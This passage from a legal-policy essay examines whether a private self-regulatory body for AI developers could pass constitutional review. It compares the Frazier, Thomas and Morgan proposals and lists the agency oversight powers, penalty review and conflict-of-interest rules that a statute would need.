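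Frazier would go further than Thomas in separating the government's work from the private body's. Under the proposal in his Cato Institute article, private organizations could do research, testing and audits, and a hybrid body could issue provisional certificates. If a decision would force a company to hand over information, punish it, suspend a model or exclude the company, an agency would have to make the decision or at least review it promptly before it took effect. Frazier also wants fixed deadlines for these reviews and one designated court for appeals against exclusion.

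His academic paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, finds the case for relying on private experts serious but incomplete, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He explains for Cato that the supervision needed to make a private regulator constitutional brings back the delays that such a regulator was supposed to avoid. This applies to rules and penalties, but much less to tests. The SRO could change its test methods every week without asking anyone, as long as a new method did not by itself block a model.

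Morgan's objection would rule out Thomas's SRO, and probably also Frazier's hybrid body if that body's certificates had legal force. It would not prevent a private laboratory from testing models for developers that volunteer, because the laboratory would hold no government power. Of the three positions, Frazier's is the easiest to defend in court today, and Thomas's plan could come close to it with fairly small changes.

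### What a statute would need

A law that gave an AI body binding powers would have the best chance of surviving if it did the following:

1. The agency approves every binding rule before it takes effect and can rewrite a rule simply because it disagrees with the policy. The SEC has this power over FINRA. FERC can only send a NERC standard back, so the grid is a riskier model to copy.
2. The agency can start, stop or take over an investigation, and only the agency can demand documents by subpoena or sue a developer.
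3. The agency reviews penalties afresh, without deferring to the SRO, and a penalty does not take effect until that review is over or the developer has let the deadline for an appeal pass.
4. The SRO cannot expel a developer before the agency has reviewed the case. If a model seems too dangerous to release in the meantime, the agency can issue a short temporary order against that model.
5. People who decide a case about a developer have no financial interest in it or in a competitor.
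6. The agency can remove the SRO's directors for misconduct and withdraw its official status.

Thomas already includes most of the first item and part of the second. He would also limit the agency's edits to subjects within the SRO's scope and require the agency to explain its edits. Those limits seem reasonable, but the agency should still be able to choose a different policy, since its inability to do so was the flaw the Fifth Circuit found in 2022.

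The fifth item would be harder for AI than for horse racing. Horse owners argued that the racing authority let people regulate their own competitors, as the law in *Carter Coal* had. They lost because the law keeps anyone with a financial interest in the horses it covers off the authority's board, and because they had no evidence of self-dealing. Thomas wants developers to elect some members of his proposed board, and the people they choose may well own shares in a developer. Those members could help write general rules, but they should stay out of decisions about individual models.

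Congress should also set the formula for the SRO's fees. The racing authority at first based its fees on the prize money at each track. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, challenged this after receiving a bill for about $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to FBT Gibbons. Thomas's levy on computing power would fall on much larger companies, which would have more reason to sue.

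Even a well-designed law would probably spend years in court. The horse owners sued in 2021, and five years later the appeals courts still disagreed about who may enforce the rules. An AI law should therefore provide that the agency takes over any power a court removes from the SRO, so that the ruling does not leave developers without a regulator.
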